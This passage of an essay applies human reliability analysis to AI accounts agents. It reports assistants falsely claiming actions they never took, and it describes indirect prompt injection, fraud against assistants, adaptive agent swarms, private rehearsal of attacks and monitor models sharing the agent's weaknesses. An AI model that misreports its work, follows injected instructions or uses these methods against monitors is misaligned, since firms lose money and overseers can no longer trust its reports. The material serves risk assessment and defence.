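The usual reply is that HRA is better at ranking weaknesses than at putting numbers on them. Swain and Guttmann claimed the same for their handbook. The simulator studies partly support this. Taken together, the estimates ranked the four hardest burst-tube tasks correctly but barely distinguished among the other five. Individual teams often got the order wrong. Some teams' estimates for a task that no crew failed and a task that most crews failed differed by less than a factor of ten.

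The analysts were better at describing how a crew might fail than at estimating how likely the failure was. Teams that wrote out the ways a task could go wrong, as ATHEANA requires, often anticipated what the crews then did. This didn't make their probabilities more accurate, because they had no reliable way to turn a good description into a number. Similarly, an analyst could foresee that a clerk will call the phone number in a fraudulent email but badly misjudge how often this will happen.

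A firm cannot avoid the error in HRA estimates by choosing the best method. OECD NEA's *Establishing the Appropriate Attributes in Current Human Reliability Assessment Techniques* (2015) rated a dozen methods on twenty attributes, including agreement with real data, and deliberately gave no overall ranking. A firm could still use HRA to decide whether its clerk more urgently needs a checklist or a second reviewer, but not to reject an agent that fails 1 time in 1,000 in favour of a clerk estimated to fail 3 times in 10,000, because the method's error is larger than that difference.

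### Better data on human error

Newer projects collect the counts that Swain and Guttmann lacked. SACADA, an American system, and HuREX, a South Korean one, gather data on reactor operators working in simulators. These records also include successful tasks, so analysts can divide errors by opportunities. IDHEAS-DATA, the NRC's collection of human error data, supplies the base rates for IDHEAS-ECA. Analysts can trace these rates back to the observations behind them, which was often impossible with THERP's tables.

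Rare errors remain hard to count. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that it may take 1,000 observations to see a single error with a probability of 0.001. It also describes SACADA and HuREX as slow and labour-intensive, because people have to label the data by hand. Even with more data, analysts would still have to make choices, such as which conditions to count and how heavily to weight them, and those choices caused much of the disagreement in the simulator studies. The data also describe trained operators in control rooms, so they are of little direct help in estimating how often a clerk who handles invoices will make an error.

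### Splitting an agent's job into steps

Task analysis, the first part of the method, is in some ways easier for an agent than for a clerk. The agent's software can log every email it opens and every record it changes, so nobody has to watch it work. Its permissions also limit the unprompted actions that Swain and Guttmann found hard to foresee. An agent without permission to make payments can't make one, however persuasive the email, unless it finds a flaw in the software around it.

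The log has to record what an agent does, because the agent's own report can be false. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, November 2026) tested 11 models as personal assistants with simulated payment, shopping and messaging applications. A language model played a fraudster who used a false identity and adjusted its story over a long conversation, trying to get the assistant to transfer money without authority or give away sensitive information such as a password. In 160 tasks in Chinese, Claude Opus 4.6 claimed 195 times to have taken an action, such as calling the police, without using the tool for it. GPT-6 did so 54 times. If the accounts agent reports that it has telephoned the supplier, the firm should check the telephone records.

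Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is harder to justify. In the clerk's event tree, the chance of skipping the call does not depend on what happened earlier in the day. In a study by He and colleagues, assistants often agreed to a trivial payment and then to much larger ones in the same conversation, because they judged each request separately and never considered the total. An assistant that has made the first payment may be more likely to make the second, so multiplying separately measured probabilities could give a result that is far too low. It is safer to test the whole task, from the first email to the changed record, and to use the steps to find where failures begin.

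### Base rates

None of THERP's nominal rates can be carried over to agents. They measure how often people misread dials or skip lines in written procedures, and there is no evidence that a language model would do these things at similar rates.

Engineers could try to build a new table for agents, with an entry for each model, but a model's failure rate can vary widely with its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives an agent. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* tested 11 models with ten system prompts. Each model judged 2,000 emails under each prompt, half of them phishing. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, let through under 1% of the phishing emails when the prompt put security first and 97% when it stressed efficiency. Under many of the prompts, the differences between models were smaller than this gap.

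Attack success also varied with the language of the conversation. In the tests by He and colleagues, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 18.1% of the time in Chinese and 43.1% in English. Gemini 3.1 showed the opposite pattern, with attacks succeeding 52.5% of the time in Chinese and 38.8% in English. The two sets of tasks also used different applications and cover stories, so language was not the only difference, but an office with foreign suppliers would still need to test in each language it uses.

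A base rate for an agent therefore applies only to one configuration of model, system prompt, tools and safeguards. It also goes out of date sooner than a rate for people. Swain and Guttmann's figures have stayed in use for over forty years because people change slowly, whereas a developer may replace a model within months. A public table of rates could help a firm decide which products to test, but the firm would need its own figure for the product as it has configured it.

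### Conditions that raise or lower the rate

Performance-shaping factors seem the part of HRA most likely to carry over to agents. People make more mistakes when hurried, and phishing emails often rely on urgency. Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, tested whether urgency also works on agents. They built 91 fraudulent websites and sent four models to them with a fictional user's personal details, in about 7,500 sessions including controls. Many of the sites came in pairs that differed in one feature, such as whether the page displayed a countdown. The researchers fixed their analysis plan before the first run.

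Agents gave away critical data, such as a social security number or a password, 4.1 percentage points less often on the urgent sites, a difference well within chance. This does not prove that urgency has no effect, but agents leaked in about 59% of sessions averaged over the study's test conditions, and doubling the odds of a leak would have raised this to about 74%. An analyst who applied THERP's doubling for stress, or SPAR-H's tenfold increase for barely adequate time, would have expected urgency to cause a large increase in leaks.

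Within matched pairs, subtle scams caused slightly fewer leaks than blatant ones, though again the difference was small enough to be chance. Across all the sites, subtle scams were followed by more leaks because they happened to imitate kinds of site where agents leaked more anyway. An office could be misled in the same way if it compared its agent's record in a busy month and a quiet one without checking whether the emails were alike.

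Written warnings had an effect, but its size depended on the model. The table gives the share of sessions in which critical data reached the attacker.

| Instruction to the agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.0% | 93.1% | 82.3% |
| One-line privacy reminder | 36.4% | 47.7% | 81.8% | 83.8% |
| Phishing checklist | 19.1% | 38.9% | 68.5% | 81.4% |
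| Stop and reflect before submitting | 24.0% | 36.1% | 60.7% | 77.4% |

The checklist cut leaks by almost two-thirds for Claude Haiku 4.5 (an HRA multiplier of 0.35) and by about 1% for Llama 4 Scout (a multiplier of 0.99). All four models have since been superseded, and these results give no basis for estimating the multiplier for their successors. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* found similar variation in false alarms. One instruction raised the share of genuine emails that were blocked by 2.6 percentage points on one model and by 65 on another. Some models that already performed well missed up to 19 percentage points more phishing when given more specific instructions to concentrate on particular signs.

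Having a way to check a story does seem to affect agents much as it affects people. He and colleagues graded their tasks into four levels. At the first two, the assistant could call a relative who would truthfully deny the fraudster's account. At the third, nobody was available to ask, and attack success rose sharply. The fraudster also knew more about the victim at that level, so the test cannot separate the two causes. The accounts office would still be wise to wait when it can't reach a supplier, whether a person or an agent is processing the request.

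### Whether the effects multiply

HEART and SPAR-H give each condition its own multiplier and combine the multipliers. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) object to this in *TEAM-SimHRA*, even for people, because stress, workload and teamwork affect each other as an accident unfolds. Researchers can test agents under two conditions separately and together.

He and colleagues ran every task a second time with a prompt injection added to the fraudster's messages. Fraud succeeded more often against eight of the 11 models and less often against the other three. The success rate rose from 16.9% to 42.5% against GPT-6, the model most resistant to plain deception, but fell from 35.0% to 15.6% against Claude Opus 4.6, so no single multiplier for "injection present" could describe both models. The researchers suggest that Opus 4.6 recognised the injection and became more suspicious of the whole conversation.

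The average loss per task fell for nine of the models when the injection was added. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from ¥3,536 to ¥891, even though the model's failure rate rose slightly. The researchers attribute the drop to the injection cutting short the fraudster's gradual escalation, so that the assistant either paid a small sum quickly or refused. A condition can therefore raise the failure rate while reducing the harm, and a multiplier on error probability would not show this.

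For two models, the study also tested a safety prompt with and without the injection. The fifth column below shows the combined rate expected if the two effects multiplied, and the last column shows the observed rate.

| Model | Neither | Safety prompt only | Injection only | Both, if effects multiply | Both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 0.6% | 68.8% | 2.3% | 45.0% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 36.9% | 56.2% | 33.6% | 50.0% |

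For GPT-5.4, multiplication underestimates the combined rate by a factor of about 20. Multiplying the odds, as SPAR-H's correction does, gives 5.7%, which is little better. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The 0.6% is one success in 160 tasks, so the true rate could be as high as about 3.4%, but even that rate would predict only 13%.

The safety prompt almost eliminated failures on ordinary fraud but reduced injection failures much less. An office that measured the prompt's benefit on ordinary fraud and applied it as a multiplier to the injection failure rate would greatly overestimate its protection against injection. Testing the combinations of conditions that the agent is likely to meet would avoid this error. HRA analysts can seldom run such tests with people, which is one reason they multiply instead.

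### Recovery

People often recover from a mistake when they get new information. In the Halden experiment, seven crews failed to start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry, but all seven started it soon afterwards, in time to protect the reactor. Most of the analysts had predicted far more failures at this second chance because they assumed that a crew that had failed once would probably fail again.

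An agent can notice a problem and still fail to act on it. Roy and colleagues looked at sessions in which the agent had said that the site seemed suspicious. Even when instructed to stop and reflect before submitting anything, the agent gave away critical data in 35.9% of those sessions. In the clerk's event tree, noticing the missing call was enough for recovery. An agent's event tree would need one branch for detecting the fraud and another for stopping, with a measured rate for each.

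Agents also seldom checked a story when they could. The 11 models tested by He and colleagues verified on average about 14.5% of the claims they had reason to check, and none verified as many as a third. GPT-6's low failure rate came mostly from general caution. At the hardest level, the person the assistant called was the fraudster's accomplice, and the call made the assistant more confident. A clerk who dials the number in a fraudulent email has the same problem, so the check has to use a number the firm already has.

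The firm might instead rely on a person to review the agent's work. Under THERP, the firm would assume that person has a 0.1 chance of missing an error, but Anthropic's paid testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands. The gap is too wide for the firm to assume 0.1 without testing its own reviewers.

Recovery carries over best when it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, as when ordinary software blocks any payment that has no confirming call on record. The analyst can then estimate how often the software fails and how often staff record calls they did not make. Recording a call that wasn't made is a familiar kind of human error, and HRA has methods and some data for it.

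### Numbers from tests, structure from HRA

HRA relies on tables because data on people are scarce. A 2018 slide deck from the Halden project, *Informing HRA by Empirical Data*, includes the question "Can data replace HRA methods?" An experiment with 14 reactor crews and four accidents counted as large, while *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* reports 220,000 evaluations of language models. A firm that can run thousands of tests on its own agent has little reason to borrow a base rate from valve operators and adjust it with multipliers that do not hold for agents.

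A firm still has to decide what to test. Suppose the accounts agent's work varies in ten ways, each with two possibilities, such as whether the supplier is expected to change banks or whether the telephone number on file is current. Testing each of the 1,024 combinations 300 times would take about 307,000 runs, and if none failed, the firm would have shown only that the failure rate for each combination was probably below 1%. A sensible way to choose among the combinations is to use HRA's task analysis and its search for error-forcing contexts to foresee how the agent might fail. The firm could then test the chosen combinations to find out how often it does.

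Tests also have a serious weakness, because they include only attacks that somebody has thought of. The most successful prompts in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* told models to compare the sender's web domain with the domain of the links in the email. One such prompt caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly blocked 3.8% of genuine ones. The researchers then tried emails from attackers who had registered a single domain for both the sender's address and the links, and prompts of this type lost up to half of their detection rate.

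The measured failure rate also depends on the skill of whoever writes the tests. He et al. designed their tasks with anti-fraud specialists, which took about an hour per task, and attacks based on them succeeded against Qwen3-8B 84.3% of the time. They also had three language models write tasks, which took much less work, but attacks based on the most effective of those sets succeeded only 31.3% of the time against the same model. The generated stories involved unrealistic sums and details that did not match the victim. Even after ten thousand such tests, a firm could estimate its agent's failure rate at little more than a third of what a competent fraudster would achieve.

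## Why an attacker differs from random error

A human error probability is an average over the situations a person meets at work. HRA analysts assume those situations arise for reasons unrelated to the person's weaknesses. For example, a gauge sticks because it is worn, whether or not the operator on duty is bad at noticing stuck gauges. A fraudster, however, looks for situations that the target handles badly and reuses the ones that work.

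### Choosing the worst case

In the ATHEANA example, the clerk had a 0.5 chance of failing when several circumstances, including an expected change of bank, occurred together. That happened for only one fraudulent request in 20, so the average chance of failure was 0.028. But a fraudster who has read the supplier's stolen email may know when the change of bank is due, and can send a request that week. The clerk is no more careless than before, but now fails half the time, which is 18 times the average rate.

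For random error, ATHEANA adds up the chance of failure over all contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. For an attacker who knows the target's weaknesses, the chance is a maximum instead:

P(failure) = the highest P(failure) in any context that the attacker can bring about

The average failure rate across contexts is a poor guide to the highest rate in any one context. An average of 0.5% could mean that every context has a 0.5% chance of failure, or that one context in 200 always fails and the rest never do.

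*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap in a small experiment. Researchers placed injected text at five points in an agent's work in each of 20 scenarios, and the attacks succeeded in 18 of the 100 combinations. They worked about 60% of the time at the most vulnerable point and never at two of the others. An attacker who can choose the point would therefore succeed about 60% of the time, rather than the 18% expected from choosing at random.

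### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Attackers seldom know the worst case in advance, so they search for it by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of making the agent fail, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^100).

Now suppose that each attempt has a 10% chance of working in 5% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate per attempt is still 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has broken nearly all the vulnerable ones, so the share of scenarios broken levels off at 5%.

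Real agents probably fall between these extremes, with some scenarios easy to break, some hard and many very hard. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, worked out the arithmetic for this case. Their data come from jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules, but the mathematics applies to any repeated attack. They describe the spread of success rates with a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, α and β. After a large number of attempts N, the share of cases still unbroken is roughly

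C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means that many cases have success rates close to zero, so that further attempts break them only slowly. The table compares three agents that all fail in 0.5% of single attempts. The last column uses α = 0.1 and β = 19.9.

| Attempts per scenario | Every scenario at 0.5% | 5% of scenarios at 10%, the rest never | Rates spread gradually |
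|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| 100 | 39% | 5.0% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 5.0% | 33% |

A tester who made one attempt per scenario could not tell these agents apart. More attempts per scenario help a lot. From 100 attempts per case, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth.

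*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why the average rises so slowly. For any single case, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, as in the 0.995^100 above, and the paper confirmed this on 159 harmful requests. A minority of those requests had such tiny success rates that they held the average down for thousands of attempts. Llama 3 8B, an older model, had no such minority, and its average rose much faster.

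A plateau at 5% protects a target only if the attacker has to keep using one scenario. An attacker who picks a new scenario at random for each attempt again has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. After the first success, the attacker knows a scenario that works one time in ten, and reusing it gives a 65% chance of another success within ten attempts. A fraudster who writes to the accounts office can usually vary the supplier, the story and the timing, so the office should not rely on the plateau.

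### Which pattern real attacks follow

*LLMail-Inject* was a public contest in which teams emailed a simulated mail assistant, trying to make it send a message its user had not requested. It drew 461,640 submissions from 839 participants over two phases (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). The contestants knew which defences they faced and learned which stages each email had passed, but could not read the assistant's replies. In the first phase, which began in December 2024, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded.

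Counting teams instead of emails gives a less reassuring figure. The last column below shows the share of teams that eventually made an assistant based on GPT-4o-mini leak a confidential profit forecast. The other figures are averages over four tasks and cover only teams that eventually succeeded.

| Defence | Failed emails before first success | Standard deviation | Teams that stole the forecast |
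|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 89 | 426 | 60% |
| Detector reading a model's internal activity | 159 | 519 | 44% |
| Language model as judge | 506 | 948 | 32% |
| All defences together | not reported | not reported | 17% |

If every email had the same small chance of success, the standard deviation would roughly equal the mean. For the classifier it was nearly five times the mean, and for the judge almost twice. Some teams got through quickly while others needed thousands of emails, as expected if success rates vary widely. Part of the spread comes from pooling easy and hard tasks. For the forecast task alone, the classifier's mean was 55 and its standard deviation 74, which is close to what a common rate would produce. Teams also differed in skill and learned as they went. The means understate the effort required because they leave out every team that gave up.

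Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that a raw success rate mixes the difficulty of a task with the effort teams put into it. A team might fail 500 times before succeeding at one task, then reuse the winning email on the next. In the second phase, which had stronger defences, no team broke GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were on. So a low success rate can mean that persistent attackers eventually get through or that they never do, and the office would need the counts for each team to know which.

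Repeated attacks on newer models also succeed less often than the single-attempt success rate would suggest. In the Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, that rate was 4.7%. If it were the same in every scenario, 38% of attacks would succeed within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The observed figures were 34% and 63%.

In November 2026, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar measured the clustering directly in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*. They ran each prompt, which contained an injected instruction, twice on a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and compared the variation in the results with what independent attempts would produce. The ratio of observed to expected variation was 1.24, where 1 would mean independence. With two runs per prompt, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24, close to the 0.2 implied by Claude Fable 5.1's browser failures.

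The most effective type of attack succeeded about half the time. Within ten attempts, an attacker who sent a different prompt of that type each time would succeed 99.6% of the time, compared with 93.6% for one who kept resending the same prompt. The second attacker would fail 16 times as often.

Differences between tasks mattered far more. Aljumaily and colleagues tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 13 tasks and calculated how the attack success rate would grow over repeated attempts. With a defence that marks outside text as untrusted, the rate rose from 44% after one attempt to 60% after ten. It would have reached 99.7% if every task had the same 44% rate. With a strict software check on the agent's actions, it stayed at 8% over ten attempts, because the attacks always worked on one task, falsifying a report that the agent was allowed to write, and never on the other 12. Both models are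 small and the attacks were fixed in advance, so the percentages mean little for a current product, but they closely match the plateau in the arithmetic.

The formula for repeated attempts therefore works reasonably well within one scenario and badly across a mixture of them. A firm should measure the failure rate p in each scenario separately and then average the results:

success within k attempts = average over scenarios of 1 − (1 − p)^k

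A scenario with no failures in 100 attempts could still have a failure rate of up to 3%, and at that rate a patient attacker would probably succeed within another 100 attempts.

### A swarm of attacking agents

All these calculations assume that an attacker's hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. But attackers learn between attempts, and AI agents can now do this learning for them. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind study from November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had teams of language models attack other language models.

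The researchers built 100 scenarios in which an agent uses several tools to complete a task and the last tool's response contains the injected text. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent record invented blood pressure readings. The attacker's goals were unrelated to the user's task and mostly harmless, so that a model could not pass just by recognising a dangerous request. An attack counted as successful only if the agent called the tool the attacker wanted with almost exactly the details the attacker specified.

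Each attack used 16 agents in eight teams of two. The agents could see the best attempts so far and leave notes for each other, and every team began with a strategy that had worked against an older Gemini model. Each agent could query the target up to 20 times, for a maximum of 320 queries per scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which at least one query succeeded.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
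|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted all three weaker Gemini attackers in every scenario. Against a swarm running on Argon itself, it resisted in 87% of scenarios at 150 queries and 66% at 320. In a further comparison that included attackers from other developers, its resistance to weaker attackers was 96.7% to 100%.

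Argon's share of broken scenarios rose by a factor of 2.6 when the query budget slightly more than doubled, from 150 to 320. If every query in a given scenario had the same chance of success, the share could have grown at most in proportion to the budget. The later queries were probably better than the earlier ones, though with only 100 scenarios the difference could be due to chance.

The attackers also improved from one scenario to the next. In a test against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon broke 65% of the scenarios within 150 queries when it started with no list of strategies, and 95% when it could add each success to a list and use it in later scenarios. In HRA terms, this is as if each operator's mistake made the next operator's more likely.

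These rates are higher than Google's customers would see, because the researchers switched off the safeguards that normally surround the Gemini models and the attackers got a score after every query. In a separate test with the safeguards on, a swarm running on GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios and succeeded in six within 25 queries. An older published attack succeeded in two.

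### A measured rate ages

Suppose a company had tested Gemini 4 Argon with only the weaker Gemini attackers. It would have recorded no failures in 100 scenarios, and the rule of three would have given a highest plausible failure rate of 3%. The stronger attacker then reached 13% against the same model with the same number of queries. The company's calculation would have been correct, but a confidence limit accounts only for chance in which scenarios were sampled, so it could not have covered an attacker that did not yet exist.

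Low attack success rates have risen sharply before when the attacks changed. Kurakin and colleagues recount that by mid-2025 fixed attacks had largely stopped working on new models. That autumn, adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defences, raising success rates from near zero to over 90% in many cases. A year later, recent Gemini models failed less than 1% of the time on attacks carried over from human contestants, but the swarm then succeeded against the best of them in a third of scenarios.

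Human error rates also change, but equipment does not learn to exploit its operators the way an attacker can learn to exploit an agent. An agent's failure rate can therefore rise even if the agent hasn't changed, so a firm should date the figure, record which attacker produced it and repeat the test when stronger attackers become available. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that a model's skill at exploiting software flaws may predict its skill at injection, which could help a firm decide when to retest, but their evidence is thin. Argon scored far above the other four attackers on a test of exploiting software flaws and was also the best at injection, but there was no clear relationship among the other four. For example, GLM-5.3 had more than twice the score of Gemini 3.8 Flash but did only slightly better against Argon.

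An office that keeps an old model is most at risk. When Argon replaced Gemini 3.6 Flash as the attacker, the attack success rate against Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 21% to 69% at 150 queries.

### An older dispute about terrorists

Risk analysts argued over the same problem after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The US Department of Homeland Security had to divide its budget among many possible targets, and national laboratories proposed the probabilistic risk assessment that they used for reactors. Analysts multiplied three estimates:

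Risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds × its consequences

The accounts office's sum has the same form: 20 fraudulent requests a year, times a 5% success rate, times the money lost each time.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. Suppose the office's agent fails 10% of the time in one half of the year, when a temporary supervisor is in charge, and never in the other half. The average failure rate is 5%, so fraudsters should expect one success from 20 attacks spread evenly over the year, but two if they find out about the bad half and send all 20 then. Cox proposed that defenders work out an attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choose the defence that leaves the attacker worst off.

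The National Research Council reached a similar view in 2008, when it reviewed the department's assessment of 28 biological agents that terrorists might release. Experts had supplied probabilities for the terrorists' choices, much as an engineer might for equipment faults. The Council's committee thought this method suited natural disasters but not an intelligent opponent who watches the defences and adjusts. It thought the analysis should calculate the probability that terrorists choose a given attack rather than take it as an input. It also found mathematical errors, and advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected them. The committee recommended using models of the terrorists' decisions in addition to event trees, and did not reject probability itself.

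Ezell and colleagues defended the method in 2010. They considered expected losses a useful first indicator of risk. They also saw "no fundamental difference" between estimating probabilities for terrorism and for natural or engineered hazards, because every probability depends on what the analyst knows at the time.

Brown and Cox (2011) answered with counterexamples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. In one, an attacker reads the defender's ranking of likely attacks and avoids those at the top, which makes the ranking wrong. In another, the attacker waits until the chance of success is high enough, so the success rate depends on the attacker's patience as much as on the defences.

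In a third example, the attacker does research first. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. A simple analysis predicts B, so the defender spends the whole budget on B. But the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. In the 40% of cases where it would not, the attacker switches to A, which is undefended. Brown and Cox calculate that defending only B saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the same budget saves 576,000. A fraudster who practises on a copy of the office's agent does the same kind of research.

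Past success rates can even rank the defender's weaknesses backwards. Brown and Cox invented these figures to show how:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better than A for both groups, but looks weaker in the totals only because the elite attackers have mostly used A. A defender who sees only the totals would therefore guard against A. If that drives the elite attackers to B, their success rate nearly doubles. A firm could misread records of attacks on agents in the same way, because contestants in public competitions vary widely in skill and choose which scenarios to attack.

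Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that the critics' methods would work beyond toy examples. Brown and Cox argued in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, their response in the same journal, that analysts cannot account for knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample cannot show how often the formula gives misleading results in practice, and neither side had much data on that.

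More information for attackers is not always worse for the defender. If the attacker in the third example could research both options, they would have a 28% chance of finding that neither works and giving up. Later work on adversarial risk analysis models the opponent's decisions without assuming that each side knows what the other knows. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes adversarial risk analysis as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis.

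Prompt injection is easier to assess than terrorism in one respect, because a firm can attack its own agent a thousand times and count how many attacks succeed. The firm can therefore measure the second term of the formula, the chance that an attack succeeds, at least for attackers it can imitate. It still has to guess the first term, how often attacks occur, and that rate will change. A fraudster who succeeds once will write again, so the agent's own failures could raise the 20 requests a year to 100.

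### Stating the attacker, the budget and the access

One could accept all this and still argue that a failure rate has a clear meaning if its definition specifies the attacker, the number of attempts and what the attacker can see, as some security rules do. The results for Gemini 4 Argon show how much each of these conditions matters.

| Attacking model | Queries | Target's reasoning visible to the attacker? | Scenarios broken |
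|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | No | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | Yes | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | No | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | No | 34% |

All four figures are correct, and they contradict each other only if quoted without their conditions. With those conditions stated, the figures let a buyer compare two agents and a developer check whether a new version is better than the last.

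An AI attacker is also easier to specify than a human one. A firm could in principle run the same swarm with the same budget against every product it considers, but it could never reassemble the same 464 contestants in the same frame of mind. This is still difficult in practice, because most developers keep their adaptive attackers private for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues could find only one that was open to reuse, the weak one that broke two of 80 scenarios.

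Even a reproducible failure rate applies only to the stated attacker. To use it as a forecast, the accounts office needs evidence that real fraudsters are no more capable. The office also cannot treat the strongest attacker tested as an upper limit, because a better one could find injections that the swarm missed. Brown and Cox recommend choosing defences that minimise the worst expected loss across a range of possible attackers. This favours safeguards that work whatever the email says, such as the confirming telephone call, over training the agent against today's most common attacks.

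The office can easily underestimate how many attempts an attacker can make, because the attacker may be able to practise in private. If the office blocks any sender after three suspicious emails, it might judge its safety by the agent's failure rate within three attempts. But a fraudster who buys the same product can make 320 attempts in private and send the office only the one that worked. The three-email limit constrains only attackers who can't practise, or whose practice doesn't carry over to the office's set-up.

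The clerk's reference rate needs the same labels, because phishing simulations mostly measure responses to a single, untailored email from an attacker who gets no feedback. Even a test that sent the clerk and the agent the same emails would leave out rehearsal. A fraudster may be able to practise on a copy of the agent whose memory resets after every failure, but cannot do this with the clerk. An agent that matches the clerk in such a test could therefore still lose the firm more money.

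## When many agents fail together

A fraudster who finds an email that fools one accounts agent can send it to every other office that uses the same product. A failure rate measured on one agent does not show how many offices would lose money at once. HRA has long dealt with a smaller version of this problem, in which people who check each other's work miss the same error.

### A checker who repeats the clerk's mistake

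Two failures are dependent if one makes the other more likely. The figure of 0.0003 for an unconfirmed change assumes that the clerk's and the colleague's failures are independent, meaning the colleague misses a tenth of skipped calls whatever made the clerk skip them. Swain and Guttmann thought full independence was even rarer in human work than complete dependence. A colleague who trained with the clerk and trusts the clerk's work may well overlook the same things.

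THERP therefore has five levels of dependence. In the table, p is the chance that the colleague fails when working independently, which is 0.1 here. The second column gives the chance that the colleague fails once the clerk has failed.

| Dependence | Chance of a second failure | Colleague's result | Unconfirmed changes at 400 requests a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.10 | One in 8 years |
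| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 0.15 | One in 6 years |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 0.23 | One in 3.6 years |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 0.55 | One in 18 months |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | One in 10 months |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that a single formula covers all five levels:

a + (1 − a) × p

Here a is the degree of dependence, which is 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. The colleague's failure rate can't be lower than a. At moderate dependence (14.3%), even a colleague with a p of almost zero would miss one skipped call in seven.

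Analysts choose the level of dependence by judgement. Swain and Guttmann advise them to assume more dependence when two tasks are close in time or place, when the tasks belong together, and when the people have similar training, status and responsibilities. An analyst who is unsure between two levels should take the higher one. The handbook illustrates the levels with a tax return. If a taxpayer checks a column of figures by adding it again in the same direction, the check has high dependence on the first attempt. Adding in the opposite direction gives low dependence. Waiting a day makes the second attempt at the arithmetic practically independent of the first, but it doesn't help with an ambiguous instruction on the form, which the taxpayer will probably misread the same way again.

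The percentages have little empirical basis. Swain and Guttmann called them interim values and chose them to give believable answers. They had earlier tried about 25%, 50% and 75% for low, moderate and high dependence, but dropped those numbers because even low dependence gave results too far from those for independence. According to Yang and Park, analysts have used the interim values unchanged for more than four decades.

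Yang and Park estimated dependence in student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, their estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level. But each estimate rests on only one or two people who failed both actions, out of 12 to 16 trials. The eight examples also include only pairs where someone failed both actions, so they probably overstate typical dependence.

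NRC's *Research Information Letter Report* (2025) covers a newer method, IDHEAS-DEP, on which the agency sought public comment that November. Under the NRC guidance, analysts determine how the first failure changes the conditions for the next action, then adjust that action's performance-shaping factors to match.

### A monitor built on the same model

Some firms use a second model as a monitor to review what the agent is about to do. Suppose a fraudulent email fools the accounts agent 1% of the time, and the monitor would miss 1% of the resulting changes if its failures were independent of the agent's. One fraudulent email in 10,000 would then succeed. THERP's moderate dependence raises that to 15 in 10,000, and high dependence to about 50. At high dependence, cutting the monitor's independent miss rate to 0.1% would still leave about 50, because nearly all the remaining failures come from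 weaknesses the two models share.

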